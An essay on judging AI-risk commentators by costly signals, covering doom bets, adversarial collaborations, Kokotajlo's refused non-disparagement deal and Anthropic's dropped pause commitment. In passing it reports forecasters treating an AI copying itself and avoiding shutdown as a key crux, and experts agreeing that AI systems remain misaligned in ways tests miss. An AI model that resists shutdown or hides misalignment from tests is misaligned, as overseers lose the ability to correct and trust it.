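Few commentators on AI risk publish forecasts that anyone can score, and a useful record takes years to build. Some offer other evidence of good faith or good judgement, such as betting money, writing with their opponents, leaving well-paid jobs or making public promises. All of these look more serious than writing "I may be wrong", but readers still learn little from a marker that involves risk or sacrifice if careless people would accept it as readily as careful ones.

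Four questions help to judge any marker:

1. Does it cost a careless speaker more than a careful one?
2. Can other people check it?
3. Can the speaker undo it later?
4. Does it show that she is accurate, or only that she is sincere?

The first is the condition from Spence's model. The second matters because a sacrifice that nobody can verify is easy to invent. The third matters because a careless speaker can safely make almost any promise if he can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep. A careful person still changes her mind when the evidence changes, but readers should be able to see her do it. The fourth is the easiest to forget, because people who sacrifice a lot for a belief are impressive even when the belief is false.

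### When the speaker pays

Governments and companies also need ways to show that they mean what they say about AI. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes four kinds of costly signal they can send. The table adapts all four to commentators.

| Kind of cost | When the speaker pays | Example for a commentator |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if she breaks a public commitment | Saying in advance what would change her mind |
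| Sunk cost | At the start | Giving up a well-paid job |
| Instalment cost | Later, and repeatedly | Publishing scored forecasts every year |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but she can recover some of it | Learning the technical literature |

An AI company ties its hands by publicly committing to test its models, and sinks costs by building the facilities to test them. In one of the report's case studies, Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. The report counts the lost head start as an instalment cost.

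Knowing when a signal burdens a speaker doesn't tell us whether it would burden a careless speaker more. Tied hands are the weakest signal on this point, because an honest person and a bluffer can both make a promise without giving anything up that day. Reducible costs can separate the two better. For example, a commentator who learns how AI models work makes up for some of the effort each time she uses the knowledge, while someone who only wants to look well read makes up for much less of it.

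### Betting on the end of the world

In a bet on whether AI will kill everyone, the sceptic needs to pay first, because the other side could never collect after winning. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) announces a bet of this kind. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

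The bet resembles a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Let $p$ be the borrower's probability that it doesn't, and $r$ the yearly return, after inflation, that he could earn elsewhere. He breaks even when the money he receives equals the expected repayment 13 years later, discounted to today:

$$100 = \frac{200\,(1-p)}{(1+r)^{13}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

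The break-even probability is about 35% with a 2% return, about 6% with a 5% return, and zero with a return of roughly 5.5%, which is why Caplan regards this as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

Taking the pessimist's side is therefore weak evidence of pessimism, because someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 40% would gain from the bet on average, as would someone who is certain of doom. Taking Caplan's side is no better as evidence of calm. Caplan himself finds the idea of doom fanciful, but someone who gave it a 30% chance and could earn 2% elsewhere should also have been glad to take his side. The calculation also holds only if the pessimist spends the money before doom comes. If he saves it until 2030, he can use it only if the world survives, and then he owes Caplan about twice as much.

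Yudkowsky, too, had motives besides money. He insisted that the announcement describe him as trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from ending.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 due on the same date as Yudkowsky's repayment. With less than four years to run, the break-even probability is about 46% at a 2% return and 40% at 5%. Colbourn needed to be much more worried than Yudkowsky did for the bet to make financial sense, so his acceptance is more informative.

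Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years, and thinks that people who took their pessimism seriously would do so. But someone who gives doom a 20% chance still has an 80% chance of having to repay. Lenders also limit what people can borrow. In a discussion of another of Colbourn's bets, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, one participant could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest, with the collateral at risk. Not borrowing therefore counts against people who call doom nearly certain and imminent, but hardly against anyone else.

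### What a bet costs a bluffer

Suppose two commentators both claim to be 95% sure of something, and each stakes $20,000 against $2,000 on it. The one who means it expects to gain $900 on average. The other privately thinks the chance is 50% and expects to lose $9,000. That $9,900 difference makes the confidence expensive to fake. If they bet $200 against $20 instead, the bluffer expects to lose only $90, and a single podcast invitation could be worth more to him than that.

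Bettors know that their bets attract publicity. Colbourn's opponent in the €10,000 bet put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, and said he wanted to raise money for animal welfare. Colbourn thought the bet would have had more "signalling value" against someone outside the effective altruism movement.

The best-known bet on AI capabilities has smaller stakes than it appears to. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, December 2024) lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI can't do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. But both men have pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides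 only who picks the charities, and each man mainly risks public embarrassment.

At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even, so readers can infer something about his view from the bet. They can infer little about Marcus's, since anyone less than 91% sure that Brundage will win should take the other side. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

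The bet has a little over a year to run. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is far out of date. The mathematical results that Planned Obsolescence assessed in 2026 must have improved Brundage's chances on the mathematical and scientific tasks. Brundage can miss two of the ten tasks and still win, so he needs all the others if the judges decide that no AI can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

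In other bets, readers can easily mistake the side with the better odds for the confident one. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even, so he could take the bet while thinking he would probably lose. He might want a somewhat higher chance than that, because the winnings would matter less to him in a country where everybody had just become much richer.

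Bettors also have to decide who will judge. Marcus and Brundage chose a panel with wide discretion. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet on dramatic economic change by 2044 in which he himself judges what is plausible. Karnofsky evidently trusts him, but a reader who knows neither man learns less from the outcome than if official statistics settled the bet.

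A bet can also show how someone behaves when he is losing. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) used measurable criteria, such as whether OpenAI's annual revenue would drop below $1.6 billion. Remmelt would win $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and lose $5,000 if it didn't, so he would break even on average if the chance of a crash was one in six. As the companies' revenues grew, he publicly lowered his estimate to a quarter and then to an eighth, and said he would stick to the bet. At an eighth, his expected loss was $1,250. His forecast looks poor, but his admission is better evidence of good judgement than most concessions, because he made it with money still at stake.

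A commenter there pointed out that comparing the size of bets makes rich people look more serious than they are. Five thousand dollars is trivial to some commentators and several months' income to others, and readers seldom know which.

Like Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract, a bet won't deter someone who is sincerely overconfident. He pays only if he turns out to be wrong, and a single loss can be bad luck. Readers can't tell much about his accuracy until he has settled many bets, which together amount to a forecasting record.

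### Opponents who work together

A commentator who writes with her opponents can't easily pass off a weak version of their argument as the strongest one, because they will read the draft. When opponents design a study or investigate a question together, researchers call it an adversarial collaboration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023. Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were forecasters with excellent records, read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote down their probabilities. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

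| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

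Some of these figures would surprise readers of either side's newspaper columns. The sceptics almost took for granted that extremely capable AI would arrive, and put the chance that it would eventually do terrible harm at nearly one in three. They disagreed with the other group mainly about timing.

Participants also had to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one. On average, one of the best cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair.

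The participants hardly changed their views, but it would be unfair to call them stubborn, because they had written down what would change their minds and most of it hadn't happened yet. The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is evidence that they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first point in that group's own summary, that human survival requires many things to go right.

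Another possible explanation is that some participants were following their colleagues as much as the evidence. For both groups, one of the more informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The choice of participants also makes the result hard to interpret. Staff at the project's funder and people in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts, while most of the sceptics came from forecasting, so the two groups differed in profession and social circle as well as in opinion.

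Scientists in other fields don't often convert each other this way either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. A commentator who finishes such a project with her opinion unchanged has still spent weeks letting hostile experts look for holes in her reasoning and left a written record of what should change her mind, which a careless person would find tedious and risky.

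### A statement both sides signed

In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop CSET hosted that July, where members of both camps tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until everyone was satisfied.

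Each side signed statements that its opponents could quote. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas accepted that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Their median dates for its arrival were 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also agreed that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

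Both sides made substantial concessions. Narayanan and Kapoor named a result that would count against their whole framework. The *AI 2027* team gave up the claim that normal life was likely to end by 2027, which many readers had probably taken from the scenario.

But people who must agree on every sentence are tempted to weaken the wording until nobody objects. All five wrote that it is "possible" that AI will match or beat human experts on existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. Hardly any outcome would count against either statement.

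They were bolder in predicting that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 already count against that forecast. They could reply that mathematics isn't quite science, or that people still chose the problems, but the forecast looks poor after less than a year. Readers might reasonably have trusted it more because such different people endorsed it. Their agreement was good evidence that none of them was exaggerating to help his own side, but they were all still too cautious about what AI could do.

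### Giving something up

Kokotajlo is the clearest case of a commentator who was willing to lose money for what he believed. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, although he believed this would cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't take their equity. He couldn't count on that when he refused, so his willingness should be judged by the sum he expected to lose.

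His refusal is about as strong as evidence of sincerity gets, because someone who only wanted to look worried about AI would have found a cheaper way to do it. It also makes his account of what he saw inside the company more credible, since he was in a position to see it and had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

His refusal in 2024 doesn't help readers decide whether his forecasts are right. He has moved them later and then earlier since *AI 2027* came out, and the refusal is equally consistent with all of them.

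Suppose another researcher turns down a $2 million job at an AI company because she thinks its talk of superintelligence is marketing. Her sacrifice would be as large as the one Kokotajlo expected to make, but they can't both be right about superintelligence. People have made sacrifices for both false alarms and false reassurance. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings announcing that the world would end that year. In 1892 the German scientist Max von Pettenkofer drank a culture of cholera bacteria to support his mistaken view that the bacteria alone didn't cause the disease, and he was lucky to become only mildly ill.

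### Anthropic's promise to pause

A public promise constrains a speaker only if breaking it would harm them. A closely watched test of this in the AI industry began in September 2023, when Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that matched rising levels of AI capability with the safeguards each required. The policy included the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. On 24 February 2026, the company published a third version without that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

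Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

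Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anyone who promises to act on a warning sign has the same incentive to avoid seeing it.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It kept its existing safeguards. It also says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors but can't make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its relevant competitors have stronger safety measures. Anthropic itself will usually have to judge whether those conditions hold.

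Critics say Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change openly before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise. But he argues that people relied on the old policy, and that its end will make it harder for them to trust Anthropic and for AI companies to coordinate. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change the terms whenever it likes. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding.

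Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. The original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Under the second version, it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, says in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he always expected large revisions and has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding commitment.

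The critics can point to one public exchange. Someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were and never said they wouldn't change. That is a fair reading of his words, but readers deciding how far to trust Anthropic also needed to know whether the conditions could change.

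The promise did affect what the company did. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, which it put into effect in May 2025. Mowshowitz agrees that even softly binding commitments were good for safety. But the pause commitment was most valuable as a guarantee of what Anthropic would do when safety became extremely expensive, and the company withdrew it before that happened. People who took the policy as evidence that Anthropic would work hard on safeguards were largely right, but anyone who expected it to pause was relying on a promise the company could rewrite.

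Anthropic lost some trust and got a round of bad headlines for rewriting it, but nobody outside the company could block the change. Under the current rules, Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

None of this proves that the 2023 promise was insincere, because people can mean a promise and later decide that keeping it would be a mistake. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. Habryka also thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. These views are compatible, and accountability matters even when a company has good reasons to break a promise, because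 without it companies would find such reasons for every promise.

Individual commentators make similar promises. A sceptic might say that she will support a halt to AI development if a system ever resists being shut down, and a worried researcher might say that he will relax if no system has done so by 2030. Either can later decide that an awkward incident doesn't count. Naming a judge in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did, would make that harder.

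### The markers compared

The table applies the four questions to the markers discussed so far. The answers are judgements about typical cases. "Sincerity" means the speaker believes what she says, and "accuracy" means her beliefs about AI tend to be right.

| Marker | Costs a careless speaker more? | Can others check it? | Can the speaker undo it? | Accuracy or sincerity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
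| Courteous, receptive wording | Hardly | Yes, but it shows little | Easily | Neither |
| Written steelman | Somewhat, unless a language model writes it | Yes, if they hold the view | Easily, by ignoring it | Neither, but may show knowledge of the other side |
| Live Ideological Turing test | Yes, if the questions are new | Yes | No | Neither, but shows knowledge of the other side |
| General hedge ("I may be wrong") | No | No | Easily | Neither |
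| P(doom) with an event, a date and what would change it | Somewhat | Partly, by testing its consistency | Yes, but visibly | Some sincerity |
| Token concession | No | Yes, by comparing it with the conclusion | Nothing to undo | Neither |
| Concession that changes a conclusion or recommendation | Yes, if the earlier view is on record | Yes | Yes, but visibly | Mostly sincerity |
| Vague prediction | No | No | Easily, by reinterpreting it | Neither |
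| Many scored forecasts on shared questions | Yes | Yes | No, if someone else keeps the record | Accuracy, on similar questions |
| Small, well-publicised bet | Hardly | Yes, if the terms are clear | Seldom | Little of either |
| Bet that would hurt to lose | Yes, if he is bluffing; no, if he is overconfident | Yes, though not how much it would hurt | Seldom | Sincerity; accuracy only over many bets |
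| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, in time and exposure | Yes, by opponents first | Not the written record | Sincerity, and knowledge of the other side |
| Large personal sacrifice | Yes, if he is bluffing; no, if he is sincerely wrong | Often | Seldom | Sincerity |
| Public promise that the speaker can revise | Not until keeping it becomes expensive | Partly, if the conditions are clear | Yes, at some cost to reputation | Some sincerity |

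## Can an outsider tell real markers from performed ones?

In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues in three steps that outsiders who look for signs of intellectual virtue will often end up trusting the wrong people.

First, the signs are easy to fake. A conspiracy theorist can look open-minded by questioning the official story and offering to debate anyone. He can look independent and free of an agenda by telling people to think for themselves, but he usually then offers misleading evidence for one conclusion. Harris cites research in which open-minded people were less likely to believe conspiracy theories, though he calls this evidence far from conclusive. In another study, people who believed conspiracy theories took other people's judgements into account about as much as everyone else did.

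Second, real experts often look bad to outsiders. Evolutionary biologists often refuse to debate creationists and discourage others from doing so, so a creationist who offers a debate seems open-minded while the biologist who declines seems closed-minded. Many scientists also tell the public to trust the science, which sounds like an order to stop thinking.

Third, experts can't solve the problem by displaying more virtue. If they only pretend, for instance by releasing data without interpreting it so that people can "do their own research", they may win trust, but the public loses the interpretation it needed. If they really change how they work, their research may suffer. A scientist who refused to rely on her colleagues' results would spend her career repeating them, if she could get funding. One who gave every discredited idea an equal hearing would waste her time and might come to believe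 some of them. Harris adds that science may even benefit from stubborn and arrogant individuals, because between them they explore many reasonable ideas thoroughly.

Harris allows that genuine open-mindedness may only require considering ideas that have some plausibility, in which case the biologist who ignores creationists isn't closed-minded. But he replies that most people don't use this standard, and that they will trust whoever looks open-minded to them.

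### When nobody knows who the pretenders are

Harris's examples are persuasive because his readers already know that the Earth is round and that species evolved, so they can see that the less reliable source put on the better display. Experts on AI risk have reached no such consensus, so each step of his argument needs to be checked again before it is applied to that debate.

The first step is sound, because a marker can be easy to fake whether or not anyone knows the right answer. The second is much weaker. If a prominent AI researcher refuses to debate someone who expects extinction, he may have better things to do, like the biologist, or he may have no good answer. His allies will assume he has better things to do, and his opponents will assume he has no answer. The two sides will swap explanations when a worried researcher turns down a sceptic. Many leading figures engage with their opponents,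 as the joint essay in Asterisk shows. We would need another way to identify the real experts on AI risk before we could find out whether they look less virtuous than the pretenders.

The third step applies only in part, because an AI researcher may well learn something from an opponent when the question is still open, whereas a biologist learns nothing about evolution from debating a creationist. Harris's point about stubbornness carries over. A researcher who spends ten years assuming that AI systems will deceive their makers, or that they won't, may find problems that a more balanced colleague would miss. The field is better off with both kinds of researcher, but neither is a good guide to how dangerous AI is overall.

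Readers can still judge commentators on the settled parts of the debate, though they have to trust someone about which parts are settled. Anyone who says at the end of 2026 that AI can't produce new mathematics, or that experts agree about extinction risk, is wrong. If a commentator keeps repeating either claim, however modestly, readers learn something about how she treats evidence.

### Judging experts takes expertise

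Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that we can't escape this problem. Philosophers say that an expert "trespasses" when she judges a dispute outside her field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who uses Goldman's five sources of evidence to decide which expert is right does much the same thing with even less knowledge.

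On Goldman's account, a novice should discount experts who merely follow one another. But scientists must constantly rely on each other, and only someone who knows the field can tell how much reliance is too much. Dissenters can always claim that the majority suffers from groupthink. Evidence about experts' interests is no easier to use. Climate sceptics may have financial reasons to mislead people, but climate scientists depend on grants and prestige, and a novice will struggle to tell which pressure distorts research more. Tobacco companies made such judgements harder by paying for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer. Levy thinks that disputes seldom last long when the experts' track records are easy to read.

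He accepts that people use these criteria, often sensibly, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts an institution, whether a university or a maverick institute, will trust the people it gives degrees or prizes to. Checking credentials more carefully won't help someone who starts out trusting bad sources.

On AI risk, starting from good sources isn't enough either. A person who trusts mainstream scientific institutions will be right about climate change, but the same institutions have honoured both Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about AI risk.

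Levy's argument is strong against using the markers to work out which side is right about AI, but weaker against the more modest aim of noticing when a marker is empty. A reader can see that a writer's concession left the rest of the argument unchanged, although she may need help to tell whether the point conceded was too trivial to matter. She can also ask sceptics whether a summary of their views is fair. She would still have to trust their answer, but people are better authorities on what they believe than on whether it is true. An outsider can therefore catch many performed markers, but she can seldom be sure that a marker that passes her checks is real.

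Levy also mentions that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, partly because the judge can build on what the rivals agree about. Projects in which both camps write down their common ground help outsiders do this.

### Credentialed people who mislead

Outsiders may rely on credentials as a shortcut. Croce and Marsili, in *Misplaced trust in expertise*, argue that false beliefs about science often persist because people trust the wrong experts, and that lost trust in experts is only part of the explanation. In surveys they cite, 76% of American adults had good or high confidence in scientists in 2016 and 77% in 2021, although a later survey found a decline. The table shows the three kinds of misleading expert they describe, with invented equivalents for AI.

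| Kind | What the person lacks | Croce and Marsili's example | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake expert | Competence in the field | Del Bigtree, a television producer who campaigns against vaccines | A salesman with no training who teaches courses on surviving superintelligence |
| Rogue expert | Adequate evidence for claims within his own field | Robert Malone, who did early mRNA research and later misreported data on mRNA vaccines | A computer scientist who cites a retracted experiment to show that AI can't deceive people |
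| Trespasser | Competence in this particular field | Shiva Ayyadurai, an engineer who said vitamin C could cure Covid-19 | A safety researcher with no biology who says exactly how soon AI will build a deadly virus |

Croce and Marsili consider rogue experts the most dangerous, because they show nearly every sign of expertise. An expert can be wrong without being rogue. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars that turned out to be an illusion, but his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell, by contrast, used the same observations to announce that aliens had dug irrigation ditches, and astronomers of his day could tell he had no grounds for it.

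A Lowell is harder to identify in the debate on AI risk because the field has no agreed standard for how much evidence a forecast of extinction needs. Putting the chance at 99% makes someone look like Lowell to sceptics, as putting it at zero does to people who are worried. Nearly everyone also trespasses a little outside their own field, since the question involves computer science, security, economics and biology.

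Croce and Marsili say that a rogue expert would become reliable again if he qualified his claims properly, for instance by calling his idea a hypothesis worth exploring. That is true if he means it. But a hedge is easy to copy, so a rogue expert who learns that audiences want one can add it without changing anything else.

They conclude that people who trust such experts often deserve less blame than philosophers have given them. The amount of blame depends on how visible the warning signs were. A person who ignores an expert's conviction for fraud is more at fault than one who couldn't have known that a professor was misreporting his own field. On AI risk, where warning signs are rare and honest experts disagree, a reader who makes a reasonable effort and still trusts the wrong person deserves little blame.

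### What suspicion costs

Readers who learn how easily people can fake good judgement may start to distrust every sign of it. Saint-Croix shows that this can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. She describes Reina, the only woman in a programming class, who notices a mistake in her professor's algorithm. If Reina points it out, the others may ignore her because she is a woman. If she lowers her voice and adds jargon to sound more expert, they may notice her trying to impress them and trust her even less. Any slip in the jargon would seem to confirm their prejudice.

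Reina is in a double bind because she risks losing credibility whether she signals or not. Saint-Croix finds a real example in a study of pregnant women of colour in the United States. One patient said medical staff treated her differently once they learned she had gone to Berkeley. She admitted part of her now mentioned it on purpose, and that she felt a little bad about using the privilege.

If an AI researcher from a little-known university speaks plainly to a parliamentary committee, the politicians may defer to the famous executive sitting beside her. If she lists her publications and carefully qualifies each claim, a hostile columnist may call it a performance. The executive can skip the credentials and caveats because he is already well known.

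Suspicious audiences may also penalise the wrong people. Saint-Croix cites research on hiring in which employers marked candidates down when they noticed attempts to manage impressions, and they noticed honest attempts more often than deceptive ones. As an invented example, suppose 100 honest and 100 dishonest commentators all signal good judgement, and readers notice and penalise 40 of the honest ones and 20 of the dishonest ones. Two-thirds of the people they penalise are then honest. Saint-Croix points out that nobody has directly studied epistemic virtue signalling outside settings like hiring, but it seems plausible that practised performers are harder to detect than nervous beginners.

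In another experiment she cites, saying "I used to be a skeptic, but..." made paranormal stories more believable only if the audience didn't suspect the speaker's motives. Such suspicion is healthy when people listen to ghost stories, but it would also lead them to discount a researcher who really did change their mind because of evidence about AI.

Saint-Croix thinks much ordinary signalling is useful. She uses woodworking jargon in a hardware shop so that the assistant knows what he doesn't need to explain. Similarly, an AI researcher who mentions that she has trained large models helps her listeners decide which questions to ask.

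Her double bind concerns prejudice against social groups, so people on either side of the AI debate should be careful about claiming to be victims of the same thing. Reina's sex has no bearing on whether the algorithm is wrong, but a commentator's employer or failed predictions may bear on whether to believe him. The two camps set similar traps for each other, though. If a worried researcher stays calm, people say she can't really believe that everyone might die, and if she gets upset, they call her hysterical.

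Sceptics are also judged by markers that can be performed. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed a blogger's more sceptical response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He called the blogger smart, substantive and clearly in good faith, which is stronger evidence from an opponent than from an ally. But Harms was especially impressed by a grave mood that he finds missing in most sceptics. That mood is easy to fake, and a sceptic who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny has no reason to show it.

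### "She is only performing"

Anyone can use the idea of performed markers to dismiss any opponent, by calling it a trick if she concedes a point and calling her a dogmatist if she doesn't. A person who reasons like this no longer learns from what his opponent does. The consistency check for P(doom) applies here too. If a concession would lower his trust in her, a refusal to concede should raise it. Before he accuses her of performing, he should be able to say what a sincere person would have written instead.

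Accusing someone of performing good judgement is itself a display, since it takes one sentence and makes the accuser look perceptive and hard to fool. Judged by the four questions above, it is no better a marker of good judgement than saying "I may be wrong".

*How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Jon Kåre Time, 2025) describes a similar exchange on Joe Rogan's podcast. The commentator Douglas Murray, who had made his name partly by attacking elite institutions, complained that Rogan kept inviting self-appointed experts. Another guest, the comedian Dave Smith, called this elitist and asked whether Murray was an expert himself. Both the complaint and the question may have been fair, but listeners learned nothing from either about the wars the two men had been arguing over.

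Members of a community can use the same tactic on each other more politely. In a discussion of *Smuggled assumptions in "declining epistemic quality"* on the EA Forum, one participant asked people to talk less about "epistemic decline", or at least to state the complaint bluntly rather than in fancy language. Saying bluntly that newcomers are less thoughtful is ruder, but it lets them ask for examples.

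Even a correct accusation of performing good judgement doesn't show that the speaker's claim is false. An empty hedge tells readers nothing about AI and is no reason to trust the writer more or less. A deliberate lie, such as an invented change of mind, does give readers a reason to doubt whatever depends on the liar's word. But it doesn't weaken the results of a published experiment that other people can repeat, even if the liar ran it.

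### An insider and his critics

Members of a community can see some things about it that outsiders can't learn from its public displays. In 2026 a blogger who works for the research organisation Forethought posted *effective altruism has very good epistemics* on the EA Forum. "Epistemics" is the forum's word for how well people form their beliefs. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to find the best ways of doing good, and many of them consider AI a grave danger.

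The blogger says he used to wonder whether the movement had adopted that view because it was accurate or because it spread easily. Getting to know some of its leaders reassured him. He would think about a philosophical argument for days, and then MacAskill would raise strong objections that had never occurred to him. He reports that more than a decade of full-time work went into MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and that many clever people discussed its ideas before publication. He also says that people he respected have often failed to impress him in person, which makes his admiration more informative than if he admired everybody.

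This is real evidence of care, and outsiders don't have it. But the blogger works in the movement he is praising, and effort doesn't guarantee accuracy. People who test their ideas on one another can also all miss the same objections. The movement misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major donor whom a jury later convicted of fraud. The blogger replies that most other people misjudged him too. That is a fair defence, but some effective altruists had known Bankman-Fried for years and still misjudged him.

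The blogger also offers evidence that outsiders can check. Effective altruists deserve credit for warning about pandemics before Covid-19 and for saying that AI would matter before most people took it seriously. The evidence would be stronger if he had started from a complete list of the movement's early warnings, including those that came to nothing. Being right that AI would be important also doesn't make them right that it could cause extinction, since many people expected AI to be important without expecting extinction.

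His other examples are weaker. He says the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid vindicated the movement's emphasis on health aid. One person replied that critics had accused effective altruists of ignoring politics, and politics then destroyed the aid programmes. The blogger also counts the movement's acceptance of longtermism as a success, because he finds the arguments for it strong. Another critic objected that longtermism is a commitment to certain values, and that the blogger had started from his conclusion. She was right that the example is circular, because only people who already accept longtermism can count the movement's acceptance of it as a success.

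He grants that many effective altruists hold implausible beliefs with extreme confidence. This is a token concession by the test for them, because he gives no example and his verdict stays the same.

The same critic said that the *AI 2027* team had fed made-up numbers into a simple model, and that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had then presented the scenario to a mass audience as "research-based". A defender answered that such modellers list many caveats, but readers ignore the caveats and then accuse the modellers of claiming rigour. Someone else thought that presentation affects what readers ignore. He pointed out that the 10th and 90th percentiles of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for superintelligence are more than a century apart, and said that nobody would guess this from a title like *AI 2027*.

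The critic then had to correct a comment she had written partly with AI, which had wrongly attributed someone else's remark to 80,000 Hours. She apologised, and after another user said her prose sounded like AI, she admitted which paragraphs AI had written and rewrote them. Readers had good reason to check her other factual claims, but the error didn't weaken her objection about longtermism, because anyone can assess it without taking her word for anything.

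### Better-informed readers

Harris suggests that the public could learn a better account of the intellectual virtues. People already know that a used-car salesman's friendliness is weak evidence of his honesty, so they could learn that an offer to debate anyone is weak evidence of expertise. On AI risk, the most useful lesson may be that a refusal to debate is also weak evidence about a person's expertise.

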